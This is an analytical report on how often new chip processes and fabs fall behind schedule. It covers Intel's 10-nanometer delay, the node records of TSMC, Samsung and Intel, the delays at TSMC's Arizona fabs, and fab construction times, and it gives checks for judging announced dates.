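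The first hint of the delay came in November 2014, when William Holt, Intel's head of manufacturing, presented slides that included the 10-nanometer process only in cost forecasts. In 2013, ahead of 14-nanometer production, Intel had shown investors charts of that process's yield and reliability, which Holt's slides updated. The 10-nanometer process was due in 2015, so it should have had a progress chart by then, although Intel could have withheld one to keep rivals guessing.

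Equipment orders were a stronger sign of delay. In April 2015, Semiconductor Engineering's *The Week In Review* reported from unnamed sources that Intel had postponed its purchases for 10-nanometer volume production from March to December. Soon afterwards, KitGuru's *Intel delays ramp of 10nm mass production due to poor yields* relayed a report that the purchases had moved again, to 2016. A fab can't start volume production without the equipment, so 2015 was impossible and 2016 looked doubtful. Three months after the first report, Intel admitted the delay on a call and cut its planned capital spending for the year by $1 billion, partly because it was putting off 10-nanometer purchases.

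At the time, the orders had other possible explanations. PC sales were falling, and KitGuru suggested that Intel might be saving money or perfecting the process. New 14-nanometer products helped settle the question. KitGuru had already mentioned Kaby Lake, an extra 14-nanometer family for 2016, before Intel confirmed it. In late 2017, when Cannon Lake should have been selling in the millions, Intel launched another 14-nanometer family, Coffee Lake. Anyone who compared the products on sale with the July 2015 promise could see, months before the April 2018 announcement, that Intel had missed it.

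These signs showed that the process was in trouble but gave little indication of how long the trouble would last. None of the 2015 reports suggested a date close to 2019. In 2018 SemiAccurate learned that Intel had reassigned three of the four fabs intended for the process and wrongly concluded that Intel had cancelled it, an error the site later admitted.

### How far the case generalizes

People remember Intel's 10-nanometer process because it was so late, which makes it a poor guide to the average delay. It had the longest of the eight gaps in Shilov's list. The list doesn't give promised dates, so it doesn't show whether the earlier nodes were on time, but nothing in it suggests that multi-year delays were normal.

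At least twice, Intel changed the transistor radically and still began production two years after the previous node. Its 45-nanometer process introduced a new insulating material and metal for the gate, and its 22-nanometer process introduced fin-shaped transistors a generation before the contract chipmakers had them. The usual explanation for the 10-nanometer delay, that Intel tried too much at once, has to account for these successes. The 10-nanometer process combined several new techniques and also pushed 193-nanometer lithography close to its limits, and a single case can't show which of these mattered more.

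The case is most useful to forecasters as evidence about the worst outcomes. Intel led the industry in manufacturing when it made these promises, and one of its eight transitions since 1999 still ended years behind plan. One in eight is a rough figure from one company's history, but it is enough that forecasters shouldn't treat a delay of several years as impossible.

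## How to judge a date for a new chip process

Intel's 10-nanometer process shows how late a new process can be, but a forecaster also needs to know how often processes are late. Intel, TSMC and Samsung make nearly all leading-edge logic chips. The table gives the dates they announced for their main processes since 2014. The slip is the time from the last day of the period the company first promised to the start of volume production, as reported by the company.

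| Process | First public target | Volume production | First product on general sale | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 14-nanometer | End of 2013 | By August 2014 | Late 2014 | Under 8 months |
| Intel 10-nanometer | 2015 | Second half of 2019 | Second half of 2019 | 3.5 to 4 years |
| Intel 7-nanometer, renamed Intel 4 | 2021 | September 2023 | December 2023 | 21 months |
| Intel 20A | 2024 | Never | Never | Dropped in September 2024 |
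| Intel 18A | Early 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 | January 2026 | 6 to 9 months |
| Intel 14A | About 2026 | Planned for 2028 | None yet | Open |
| TSMC N5 | First half of 2020 | First half of 2020 | October 2020 | None |
| TSMC N3 | 2022 | 29 December 2022 | September 2023 | None |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 | 2026 | None |
| TSMC A16 | Second half of 2026 | Expected around the end of 2026 | Expected in late 2027 | Open |
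| Samsung 3-nanometer | 2021 | June 2022 | Smartwatch, July 2024 | 6 months |
| Samsung 2-nanometer | 2025 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | None |

Of the ten processes with a known outcome, four were on time, three were less than a year late, two were at least a year late, and Intel dropped one. The overall on-time rate of 40% doesn't describe any of the three companies well, since TSMC met all three of its dates, Samsung met one of two, and Intel met none of five. Even TSMC's record is thin evidence, because a company with a 50% chance of meeting each date would meet all three one time in eight. The list also leaves out several older TSMC and Samsung nodes, and Intel's 20A and 18A hardly count as two independent cases because they were successive steps in one development program.

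### Intel's 7-nanometer delay and the end of 20A

Intel planned to use EUV lithography for its 7-nanometer process, which should have removed one cause of the 10-nanometer delay. But in July 2020 Intel announced that the process was 12 months behind schedule because a defect kept yields too low to be economical (Pressman, 2020, *Intel has fallen behind again on its next big chip manufacturing improvement*). Bob Swan, by then the permanent chief executive, said Intel had "root-caused the issue" and saw no fundamental roadblocks. He expected the first products in late 2022 or early 2023, but they went on sale in December 2023, eight or nine months after the end of that period. Krzanich had said much the same about the 10-nanometer yield problem in 2018, so a chipmaker's statement that it has found the fault is weak evidence that it will meet its next date.

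Swan also said Intel might use another company's fabs, a contingency it had never offered before. Intel then had TSMC make the main computing dies for Ponte Vecchio, a data-center GPU that was supposed to be Intel's first 7-nanometer product.

Intel did something similar with 20A. It was meant to introduce two large changes together: a transistor whose gate wraps all the way around the channel, and backside power, which moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Intel dropped 20A in September 2024 to concentrate on 18A, which included both changes (The Next Platform, *Fixing Intel Foundry Is Like Stopping Tripping Down The Stairs*, 2025). The desktop processors meant for 20A came out that autumn on a TSMC process.

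So a chip can still ship after its planned node is dropped, if the designer can move it to another process with spare capacity. Intel could still find room at TSMC in 2024, but a designer looking for N3 wafers in 2026 would have had a much harder time.

### What "volume production" can mean

Chipmakers have no common standard for what they must achieve before announcing volume production. Intel's 18A process met the company's own definition in late 2025 with yields good enough to begin making laptop chips but not yet commercially comfortable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress, but still lags behind*. Intel didn't expect yields to reach the industry's usual level until 2027. In January 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said yields matched internal plans but were "still below where I want them to be" (Tan and Zinsner (2026), in *CEO/CFO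 Earnings Call Comments*).

The ramp went better after that. By April, Tan and Zinsner said yields were ahead of internal projections, and in July they said 18A output was about 25% above target and more than 50% higher than a quarter earlier. They didn't give an actual yield in these statements, and an outsider can't tell how demanding the internal targets were. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, noted in October that work on product margins and outside customers' programs was still unfinished.

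A process can also be in volume production for only one customer or one undemanding chip. Samsung began 3-nanometer production in June 2022 with chips for cryptocurrency mining. These chips are small and repetitive, so a new process can make them long before it can make a good phone processor. Samsung's first 3-nanometer chip in a mainstream consumer product went into a smartwatch in July 2024. If that chip is the milestone, the slip grows from six months to two and a half years. Intel's factories make chips mostly for Intel itself. In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers brought in $293 million of the foundry division's $5.8 billion in revenue, or about 5%, so although 18A was in volume production, it was not yet much use to an outside designer of AI chips.

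Names and specifications can also change. Korean newspapers reported in 2024 that Samsung had relabeled its second-generation 3-nanometer process as 2-nanometer. If so, the on-time entry in the table is weaker evidence of meeting a schedule than it appears. TSMC's original N3 arrived on time with a memory cell about 5% smaller than N5's, but most customers waited for N3E, a simpler version that went back to the larger N5 cell.

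A process can also officially enter volume production well before it produces many chips. TSMC announced the start of N3 volume production with two days left in 2022, and its annual report for 2025 counted 2022 as the first of N3's four years in volume production. N3 first appeared in TSMC's reported revenue in the third quarter of 2023, at 6% of wafer sales. N2 followed almost the same path and reached 8% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因* (蘇, 2026). Both nodes took about three quarters to go from the announcement to a noticeable amount of silicon. Anyone estimating chip supply should add that time even when the process is on schedule.

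### Why TSMC's dates have held

One popular explanation is that TSMC changes fewer things at once. It kept its old transistor design for N3, switched to a gate-all-around transistor with N2, and left backside power for A16. Even A16 keeps N2P's gate density and changes as little as possible on the front of the chip, according to 李 in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*. Intel put both gate-all-around transistors and backside power into 20A, which it later dropped.

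But the number of new techniques is a poor predictor of delay across the rest of the table. Samsung's 3-nanometer process and TSMC's N2 each had one large change, the move to gate-all-around transistors, but Samsung's process was half a year late and TSMC's was on time. Intel's 7-nanometer process had one obvious new technique, EUV, and was 21 months late, while its 18A process had two and was less than a year late. How a company introduces a technique may matter more. TSMC first used EUV in volume on N7+, a variant of an older node, before N5 depended on it, and Intel tested backside power on an existing transistor design before combining it with gate-all-around transistors in 18A.

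Another explanation is Apple, which launches new iPhones every autumn and buys a large share of each new node's early output. That gives TSMC a deadline and a big order for one chip of moderate size. This explanation fits N5, which was ready in time for the 2020 phones, better than N3 and N2, which each started production too late for that year's iPhone. The yearly launch may still have helped by setting a date for the ramp that followed. Samsung had no comparable outside customer for its 3-nanometer process, and Intel could always sell another year of chips made on an older process. TSMC's A16 node will be a partial test of this explanation, since Apple is reportedly skipping it.

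TSMC's advantage also comes partly from how it words its promises. It usually promises production in a particular year or half-year and starts near the end of that period. In October 2025 Wei said A16 would enter volume production in the second half of 2026, as TrendForce (2025) reported. By August the target was the fourth quarter, and at the end of November TSMC said large-scale production would begin around the end of the year, according to 张. If TSMC had promised the middle of the year for its last two nodes, N3 would have been six months late and N2 three to six months late, about as late as Samsung's 3-nanometer process and Intel's 18A.

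TSMC is also cautious about equipment. 张 reported that Wei said in October that TSMC would wait until 2030 to adopt High-NA EUV, a newer type of EUV machine that prints finer lines, because he expects it to be mature by then. TSMC does all of these things at once, so we can't tell from ten processes which matters most. The wording of its promises is the easiest to correct for. When TSMC says "2028", a forecaster should assume the end of 2028.

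### Why AI chips come later

Phones usually get a new TSMC node well before AI accelerators do.

| Node family | First iPhone on sale | Early AI accelerator | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | September 2018 | Nvidia A100, May 2020 | 20 months |
| N5 | October 2020 | Nvidia H100, October 2022 | 24 months |
| N3 | September 2023 | AMD MI350, June 2025 | 21 months |

The main reason is size. A phone processor covers about one square centimeter, while a large accelerator die covers about eight. By the yield formula used earlier for Intel's laptop and server chips, a process with 0.4 fatal defects per square centimeter would yield 67% for the phone chip and 4% for the accelerator. Once the defect rate falls to 0.1, the yields rise to 90% and 45%. Accelerator designers can salvage many faulty dies by switching off the broken parts, and Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks working.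 Even so, accelerator designers gain far more than phone makers do from waiting a year or two while phone orders pay for the improvement.

They also lose fairly little by waiting. TSMC says A16 chips run up to 10% faster than N2P chips at the same power, or use up to 20% less power at the same speed. A new chip architecture, more memory or a larger package can improve performance by much more than that between generations.

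The lag between phone chips and AI chips partly protects AI chips from a late node. Suppose a designer plans to launch an accelerator 20 months after the first phone chips on a node, and yields take 12 months of phone production to rise enough to make a large die affordable. The plan has eight spare months, so the accelerator can still be on time if the node is six months late, but a 14-month delay would make it six months late. A late node also affects AI chips indirectly, because phone makers stay on the old node and compete with accelerators for wafers there. A year's delay to N2, for example, would have made the N3 shortage of 2026 worse.

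This cushion is shrinking. AMD planned to use N2 for the computing dies of its MI450 accelerators in 2026, the node's first year of real output. No phone chip is due to use A16 before AI chips do. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer, for its Feynman GPUs, and TSMC expects the first A16 chip about a year after production begins. A delay to A16 could therefore delay an AI chip by almost as long, unless Nvidia could fall back on N2P. It is unclear how hard that would be, because 李 emphasizes how compatible the two processes are, while 张 reports that A16 needs extra design work.

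### Checking a new date, with Intel's 14A as an example

These checks start with the ones that can most easily make the rest pointless:

1. Establish which milestone the company promised, and for whose chips.
2. Find the first date it gave and every change since.
3. See what happened to its earlier promises made about as far ahead.
4. List what is new in the process and whether there is a fallback.
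5. Compare the design kits, test results and equipment spending with the date.
6. Look for outside customers who have committed a product.
7. Add the time an AI chip needs after the first products.

Intel's 14A is a good process to try them on because Intel has promised a lot and published a fair amount about its progress. In July 2026, Intel scheduled risk production of its own 14A products for the second half of 2027 and high-volume production for 2028. Neither date applies to outside customers' chips. The milestone to judge is therefore high-volume production of Intel's own 14A processors by 31 December 2028.

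Intel's 14A process may be ahead of one company schedule but behind an earlier one. Bada (2026), in *Intel 14A*, reported in July that Intel was a year ahead of its own production schedule. On the earnings call, Tan said only that Intel remained on track for risk production in 2027 and had now fully committed to high volume in 2028. Press coverage of Intel's February 2024 roadmap gave 2026 as the start of 14A production, though the slide may have meant an earlier stage of development. If 2026 is the right baseline, 14A is a year or two late.

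Intel has a mixed record on comparable promises, made roughly two to three years ahead. The date it gave in 2015 for 10-nanometer chips was off by one and a half to two years, and the date it gave in 2020 for 7-nanometer chips was off by eight or nine months. In early 2024 Intel was promising two 18A products for 2025. It shipped the first versions of the laptop chip, Panther Lake, just before the end of that year, but didn't launch the server chip, Clearwater Forest, until the second quarter of 2026. Intel narrowly met one of these four dates, and it came much closer on the two 18A products than on the earlier chips.

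The technical risk looks lower for Intel's 14A than it was for 18A. 14A uses second-generation versions of 18A's transistor and backside power, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (2026). The main new element is High-NA EUV equipment, which TSMC is putting off until 2030. Intel has said it can print the same designs with ordinary EUV machines if necessary.

The best evidence on timing is the release of the process design kit (PDK), the set of rules and models that engineers need to design chips for a process. Version 1.0 is the one they can safely finish a design on. Intel released it for 18A in July 2024, shipped the first chips about 17 months later, and described them as in full volume ramp 21 months after the release. For 14A, Intel released version 0.9 in October 2026, as it had promised, and in early December its finance chief, Dave Zinsner, said 1.0 would follow soon. If 1.0 comes out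 in January 2027 and 14A keeps 18A's pace, the first chips will ship around June 2028 and the full ramp will come around October, about three months before the deadline.

Other signs of progress are encouraging but hard to weigh. Tan says 14A's defect density and transistor performance are ahead of 18A's at the same stage, but 18A was late, so this is weak evidence that 14A will be on time. Zinsner made a better comparison when he said Intel had "not seen this performance since 22nm", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. The 22-nanometer process kept to Intel's old schedule, reaching production two years after the node before it. Intel has also raised its 2026 capital budget to more than $20 billion and expects to spend significantly more in 2027. It is placing equipment orders now, whereas in 2015 postponed equipment orders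 were the clearest early sign that 10-nanometer would be late.

Outside demand is less certain. Tesla has confirmed that Terafab, the chip factory project it shares with SpaceX and xAI, will use 14A, making it the first major customer. But in October, TSMC was also discussing manufacturing with Terafab and insisting on running any joint factory. Nvidia, Apple and others are reportedly still evaluating 14A. Intel expected design commitments between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027, so a lack of further announcements by next summer would be a bad sign.

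This evidence supports roughly even odds that Intel makes its own 14A processors in high volume by the end of 2028, and perhaps an 80% chance by the end of 2029. These are judgments, since four earlier promises are too few to calculate the odds from. A large AI accelerator from an outside designer would probably come later. If it followed Intel's first chips by the usual 20 months or so, it would arrive in 2030 even if Intel kept to its schedule, so a compute forecast for 2028 or 2029 shouldn't rely on 14A accelerators.

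## What delayed TSMC's fabs in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab fell behind schedule even though its chip process was ready. The fab makes chips on N4, an improved version of N5 that TSMC was already producing in Taiwan at the time. The fab still opened in the year TSMC had first promised. The second fab fell further behind but has since recovered most of the lost time.

### The promises and the slips

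In May 2020 TSMC (2020) announced one fab in Arizona, which would start construction in 2021 and production in 2024, with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. Construction started in April 2021. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said on the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) that production would slip to 2025. Six months later the target was the first half of 2025. The fab began commercial production in the last quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

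TSMC had already started building the second fab by December 2022, when it promised 3-nanometer production there in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). In January 2024 Liu changed the date to "'27 or '28" (Insider Monkey, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*), and in April the company settled on 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027, and by October it expected production in the third quarter of 2027.

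The table measures each slip from the last day of the promised period. The second fab's slip is based on an assumed production start in the third quarter of 2027.

| Fab | Promise made | Promised for | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | May 2020 | 2024 | None |
| First | July 2023 | 2025 | 12 to 15 months early |
| First | January 2024 | First half of 2025 | 6 to 9 months early |
| Second | December 2022 | 2026 | 6 to 9 months late |
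| Second | April 2024 | 2028 | 15 to 18 months early |
| Second | January 2026 | Second half of 2027 | 3 to 6 months early |

The plan for the first fab allowed 44 months from April 2021, and the work took 42 to 44, a slip ratio of about 1. The second fab's ratio would be about 1.2, counted from December 2022. Its longest projected delay was 24 months, of which TSMC now expects to recover 15 to 18.

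TSMC's 2020 announcement gave a planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month but no date for reaching it. By early 2026 the first fab was probably near full capacity at about 24,000 wafers a month, according to Construction Owners. It may have passed 20,000 at any point in the preceding year.

### How a late fab opened on time

TSMC may have been working to an earlier date than the one it had announced. Shilov (2023) reported in *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* that the company had expected the fab to be operational by early 2024. A one-year delay would move that to early 2025, the target TSMC gave in January 2024. The installers would then have had to make up only a few months to finish in 2024.

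However, *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) gives the earlier target as late 2024. If so, there was no hidden slack, and the announced delay disappeared almost entirely. Liu's description of the schedule as "aggressive" fits Shilov's version better, since the 44 months implied by Gordon's date would be slow for a company that has built fabs in Taiwan in little more than two years.

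Either way, a forecaster who relied on the July 2023 announcement and assumed production would start at the end of 2025 would have been at least a year too pessimistic. TSMC usually delivers near the end of the period it promises, and it did so under its original Arizona schedule but not under the revised one.

### Where the time went

The two fabs lost time at different stages, which helps in judging the explanations.

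| Stage | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Start of construction to finished building | About 14 months | At least 2 years |
| Finished building to tool move-in | About 6 months | At least 9 months |
| Tool move-in to volume production | 22 to 24 months | About 9 to 12 months, planned |

The first building was complete by the middle of 2022, only a little behind schedule. TSMC began moving in tools that December. According to Shilov, equipping a cleanroom normally takes about a year, but in Arizona TSMC took nearly two years to get from the first tools to volume production, so most of the delay came after the building was finished.

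The second fab's building took much longer to construct than the first's. TSMC's status page lists the structure as completed in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) puts tool move-in at the fourth quarter of 2026. The two buildings' completion dates may not be quite comparable, because a complete structure can still lack a working cleanroom. But a shortage of people to install equipment can't explain the slow construction, which came before the fab was ready for equipment.

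### The dispute over skilled labor

Liu blamed the first fab's delay on a shortage of workers who knew how to install equipment in a chip plant. Each machine needs connections for power, exhaust, pure water and hazardous gases, and a small leak or slight contamination can ruin wafers. TSMC brought in technicians from Taiwan to do some of the work and train local crews. Gordon cites a report that the company was seeking visas for about 500 people, while 12,000 were working on the site each day. If that number is right, TSMC needed to add about 4% to the site's workforce to get the particular skill it lacked.

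Arizona's construction unions rejected this account. In 2023 Arizona Pipe Trades 469, which represents plumbers and pipefitters, petitioned Congress to block the visas. Aaron Butler, president of the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, blamed poor management for the delay and accused TSMC of using it as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers.

Each side had something to gain from its version, since TSMC was asking for visas and subsidies and the unions were protecting their members' jobs. Their accounts are partly compatible. Shilov wrote that local workers were unfamiliar with TSMC's requirements, which could be true even of a skilled pipefitter if TSMC never explained how it wanted the pipes installed. Gordon added that TSMC had a reputation for long hours and rigid management, while competitors such as Intel paid well for the same scarce workers.

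TSMC and the trades council had signed an agreement by January 2024. According to Insider Monkey, it covered training, safety, local hiring and regular communication. The fab reached production within a year, earlier than TSMC was then predicting. This is consistent with the dispute having slowed the work, but the installers also had another year of experience by then.

State and city officials have described the workforce more favorably. In the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, published in July 2026, Governor Katie Hobbs praised the workforce's rapid growth. The city also described new training programs to meet the demand for skilled workers, which suggests that officials agreed there was a shortage. They were celebrating an investment, so they had little reason to discuss who was to blame for the delay.

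Gordon suggested that the weak chip market of 2023 may have been another reason for the delay. TSMC expected its revenue to fall by about 10% that year and planned to spend near the bottom of its $32 billion to $36 billion capital budget, so slow installation would have suited it. But if TSMC had wanted to delay the fab, it probably wouldn't have flown in hundreds of technicians to speed it up. In the same call, TSMC also kept its Japanese fab on schedule for late 2024, though this is only suggestive because that fab was designed for much older processes. On balance, the shortage of experienced installers is the best explanation for the first fab's delay, with TSMC's own management as a probable contributor.

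### Permits, costs and subsidies

In January 2025 C.C. Wei, Liu's successor as chairman, said at National Taiwan University that every step in Arizona needed a permit and took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. He said TSMC had also spent $35 million working out some 18,000 rules for the plant, because local regulations didn't cover one like it. Since the first building was only slightly late, though, permits probably explain little of the 2023 postponement. They mattered more for the third fab. TSMC broke ground on it in April 2025, earlier than planned, after obtaining an air permit and asking the federal government to help speed up approvals, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025).

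High costs seem to have affected TSMC's bargaining more than its building speed. Liu said in 2023 that labor had cost a little more than expected and overseas fabs were more expensive because they were smaller and had fewer suppliers nearby. In October 2026 TSMC expected its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points that year and by three to four points in the next few years, 张 reported. Despite these costs, TSMC was speeding up in Arizona.

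TSMC was bargaining for subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that set aside $52 billion to support chip manufacturing in the United States. Gordon reported that TSMC hoped for about $15 billion but disliked some of the conditions, including profit-sharing. When Liu postponed the second fab in January 2024, the government had not yet awarded TSMC anything. He said that TSMC was still discussing which technology to put in the building, and that the choice depended partly on how much the government would provide. Announcing a delay during a negotiation also puts pressure on the other side, so his remark may have been partly tactical.

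The second fab's schedule weakens the subsidy explanation. In April 2024 the government offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants, and TSMC agreed to add a third fab. But it set the second fab's date at 2028, the later of the two years Liu had mentioned. If money had been the main obstacle, the grants should have brought that date forward. The comparison is imperfect because the plan had become more ambitious by then, with TSMC also intending to make 2-nanometer chips in the second fab, as Verdict reported.

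### What changed when AI demand rose

Liu gave a simpler reason in the same January 2024 call, saying that what TSMC installs in an overseas fab depends on what customers in the region want when the building is ready. TSMC had similarly switched its plans for a fab in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, from 28- and 7-nanometer chips to 2-nanometer chips.

In mid-2023, AI processors for servers brought in about 6% of TSMC's revenue, and the company expected that share to reach only the low teens within five years, so it had little reason to hurry a second American fab. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, grew from 44% of revenue then to 68% by the third quarter of 2026. By that time, TSMC had run short of cleanroom space for N3, the process planned for the second Arizona fab.

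In January 2026 Wei said that American customers had urged TSMC to start production there sooner. Because the building was already complete, TSMC could respond by bringing in the equipment earlier. If it had delayed the building too, it would have had nowhere to put the machines and might not have been able to start any sooner. TSMC also wanted evidence that the demand would last. According to 张, it sent its own teams to check whether American data centers were being built and would have power.

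Demand therefore best explains the second fab's changing dates, though subsidies had a secondary influence. Demand accounts for both the postponement and the acceleration, while costs and labor conditions in Arizona didn't improve nearly enough to explain the acceleration. Forecasters should be careful about assuming a similar delay for a fab that customers are waiting for.

### How much faster TSMC builds in Taiwan

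TSMC broke ground on Fab 18 in Tainan, its main site for N5, in January 2018 and began volume production there in the first half of 2020, 23 to 29 months later. The first Arizona fab took 42 to 44 months, about one and a half to two times as long. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* says fabs normally take about two years in Taiwan and that Arizona took nearly five. The Arizona figure is too high if it counts from groundbreaking, and still somewhat high if it counts from the May 2020 announcement, which was closer to four and a half years before production.

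The second Arizona fab will have taken at least 55 months if it opens on its current schedule. Those months reflect both TSMC's decision to wait and local building conditions, so they're a poor measure of how fast anyone can build a fab in Arizona.

TSMC's current schedules in Taiwan are still much shorter. The company planned to break ground on an A14 fab in Taichung in November 2025 and begin risk production in 2027, according to AnySilicon's *TSMC to Break Ground on 1.4nm “A14” Fab on November 5* (2025). In October 2026 it announced another N3 fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. These dates are only planned, and Tainan has experienced crews and suppliers nearby, which the first Arizona fab lacked.

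### The third, fourth and fifth fabs

TSMC has promised volume production at its third Arizona fab by the end of the decade. Focus Taiwan said in January 2026 that equipment installation there would begin later that year, but in July Chen gave the start date as September 2027. Focus Taiwan may have confused the third fab with the second, which was due to receive its tools in 2026. If Chen is right and installation takes about a year, as TSMC plans for the second fab, production could begin in the second half of 2028.

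By April 2026, TSMC had started initial work on its fourth Arizona fab and its first advanced packaging plant in the state, and it wants the packaging plant working before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Until a suitable packaging plant opens nearby, AI dies made in Phoenix will need spare packaging capacity elsewhere.

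TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on December 4, 2026, without giving a production date. AMD plans to make future chips on A14 in Arizona, but it hasn't given a date either. If the fifth fab takes as long as the first Arizona fab did, it would begin volume production around mid-2030. Even at the pace of Fab 18 in Tainan, it would not start before about November 2028.

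## How to judge an opening date for a new fab

A new fab takes about two years to build on average, but recent American ones have taken about three and a half. The longest delays of the past few years happened because Intel and Samsung lacked customers and slowed down, and had little to do with how fast they could build.

### How long construction takes

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, or about 22 months. Japan was the fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. China averaged 701 days, the Americas 736 and Southeast Asia 781.

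The averages also changed over time. The United States got slower, while China and Taiwan got faster.

| Country | Earlier average | Average, 2010–2020 | New fabs, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 665 days (1990–2000) | 918 days | 22 |
| China | 747 days (2000–2010) | 675 days | 95 |
| Taiwan | 703 days (2000–2010) | 642 days | 27 |

The averages for 2010–2020 are probably too low. VerWey's sample includes only fabs that were producing by December 2020, so it would include a fab begun in 2018 only if it was built quickly. This matters most for China, which built more fabs each decade. The averages also mix small fabs with huge ones and leave out expansions of existing sites, which are common at TSMC and Samsung.

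Slow permitting, which VerWey blames for part of the American slowness, can't explain most of the rise from 665 to 918 days. His count starts when construction does, and by then a builder already has the permits it needs to begin. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* points instead to a shortage of construction workers and of American builders who have worked on fabs. Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, says a fab takes about 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan, including permits and design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte attributes the gap to slower American permits and to American crews not building around the clock.

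Recent American fabs have taken longer than VerWey's 918 days (about 30 months). Texas Instruments broke ground on a fab in Sherman, Texas, in May 2022 and began production in December 2025, 43 months later. TSMC's first Arizona fab took 42 to 44 months, and Micron's first new Idaho fab will have taken 44 or 45 if it stays on its current schedule. Three fabs are a small sample, but their times are close, so 43 months is a better starting estimate than 30 for an American fab whose builder doesn't pause the project. Newer fabs may be slower to build everywhere. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months, compared with VerWey's Japanese average of 19.

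Readers can use these durations to check an announced date quickly. Semiconductor Digest reported that SEMI, the industry association whose data VerWey used, expected 18 new fabs to start construction in 2025 and most of them to begin operating in 2026 or 2027. That is reasonable at the world's average pace, but an American fab in the group would probably open in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

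### The stages between an announcement and a working fab

| Stage | What has to happen | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Regulators approve air emissions, water use and any damage to wetlands | Public permits and environmental reports |
| Shell | Crews pour the foundations and put up the structure | Satellite images and site photographs |
| Cleanroom | Contractors install filtered air, pure water, gases and power | Contractors' announcements, though little is visible from outside |
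| Tool move-in | Machines arrive and installers connect them | Company statements and equipment orders |
| Qualification | The fab makes test wafers and customers approve the chips | Reports of samples and approvals |
| Ramp | The fab adds machines and raises its yield | Revenue and wafer counts |

In the United States, a fab needs state, local and federal approvals before construction can begin. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* describes air permits as traditionally the main obstacle. It also warned in 2022 that federal subsidies could add another, because a federally funded project may need a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which could delay the start of construction.

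A photograph of a finished building is weak evidence of when a fab will make chips. The shell accounts for only 20% to 40% of a fab's cost, according to VerWey, and most of the rest goes on equipment. One EUV machine fills 40 freight containers, and installers have to connect hundreds of other machines.

"First wafers" is also an early milestone. Samsung finished adapting Tesla's AI5 chip to its 2-nanometer process in July 2026, for production in Taylor, Texas. Nam (2026) explains in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* that a fab then has to make the photomasks and engineering samples, and the customer has to approve the samples before mass production starts. Micron likewise expects customers to begin qualifying its Idaho memory only after the first wafers come out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron details new U.S. fab projects*.

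### What chipmakers promised and where the fabs stand

The CHIPS Act offered chipmakers grants and tax credits, and other governments made similar offers. The table shows fabs announced around 2022, with their status in early December 2026. Slips are measured from the last day of the first promised period, and those for unfinished fabs assume that the current target date holds.

| Fab | Products | First promise | Status | Slip |
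|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Ohio | Advanced logic | 2025 | Under construction, due in 2030 or 2031 | 5 to 6 years |
| Intel, Magdeburg | Advanced logic | 2027 | Cancelled in July 2025 | Never opened |
| Samsung, Taylor | Advanced logic | Second half of 2024 | Installing tools, full production due in early 2027 | About 27 months |
| Micron, Idaho (first) | Memory | 2025 | First wafers due in mid-2027 | 18 months |
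| Micron, New York (first) | Memory | "Latter half of the decade", then 2028 | Foundations begun, first wafer due in 2030 | 2 years against 2028 |
| Texas Instruments, Sherman | Analog and embedded chips | 2025 | In production since December 2025 | None |
| TSMC, Kumamoto (first) | Older logic | End of 2024 | In production since December 2024 | None |

Both fabs that kept their dates make chips on older processes. Texas Instruments sells analog chips for years after designing them, so it can fill a fab without relying on one big customer or a new process. In Kumamoto, TSMC had a large Japanese subsidy, crews who worked day and night, and Sony as a partner and customer from the start. It is hard to tell which of these advantages mattered most, but Intel's Ohio project had no outside customer like Sony.

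Reports conflict about when production starts at Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas. In September 2026, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that production had begun. Two months later, *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) reported that Samsung was still installing and testing equipment. The September report may have been referring to work on a few early wafers. On December 4, *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) still put the start of operations at the end of the year and full-scale production in early 2027.

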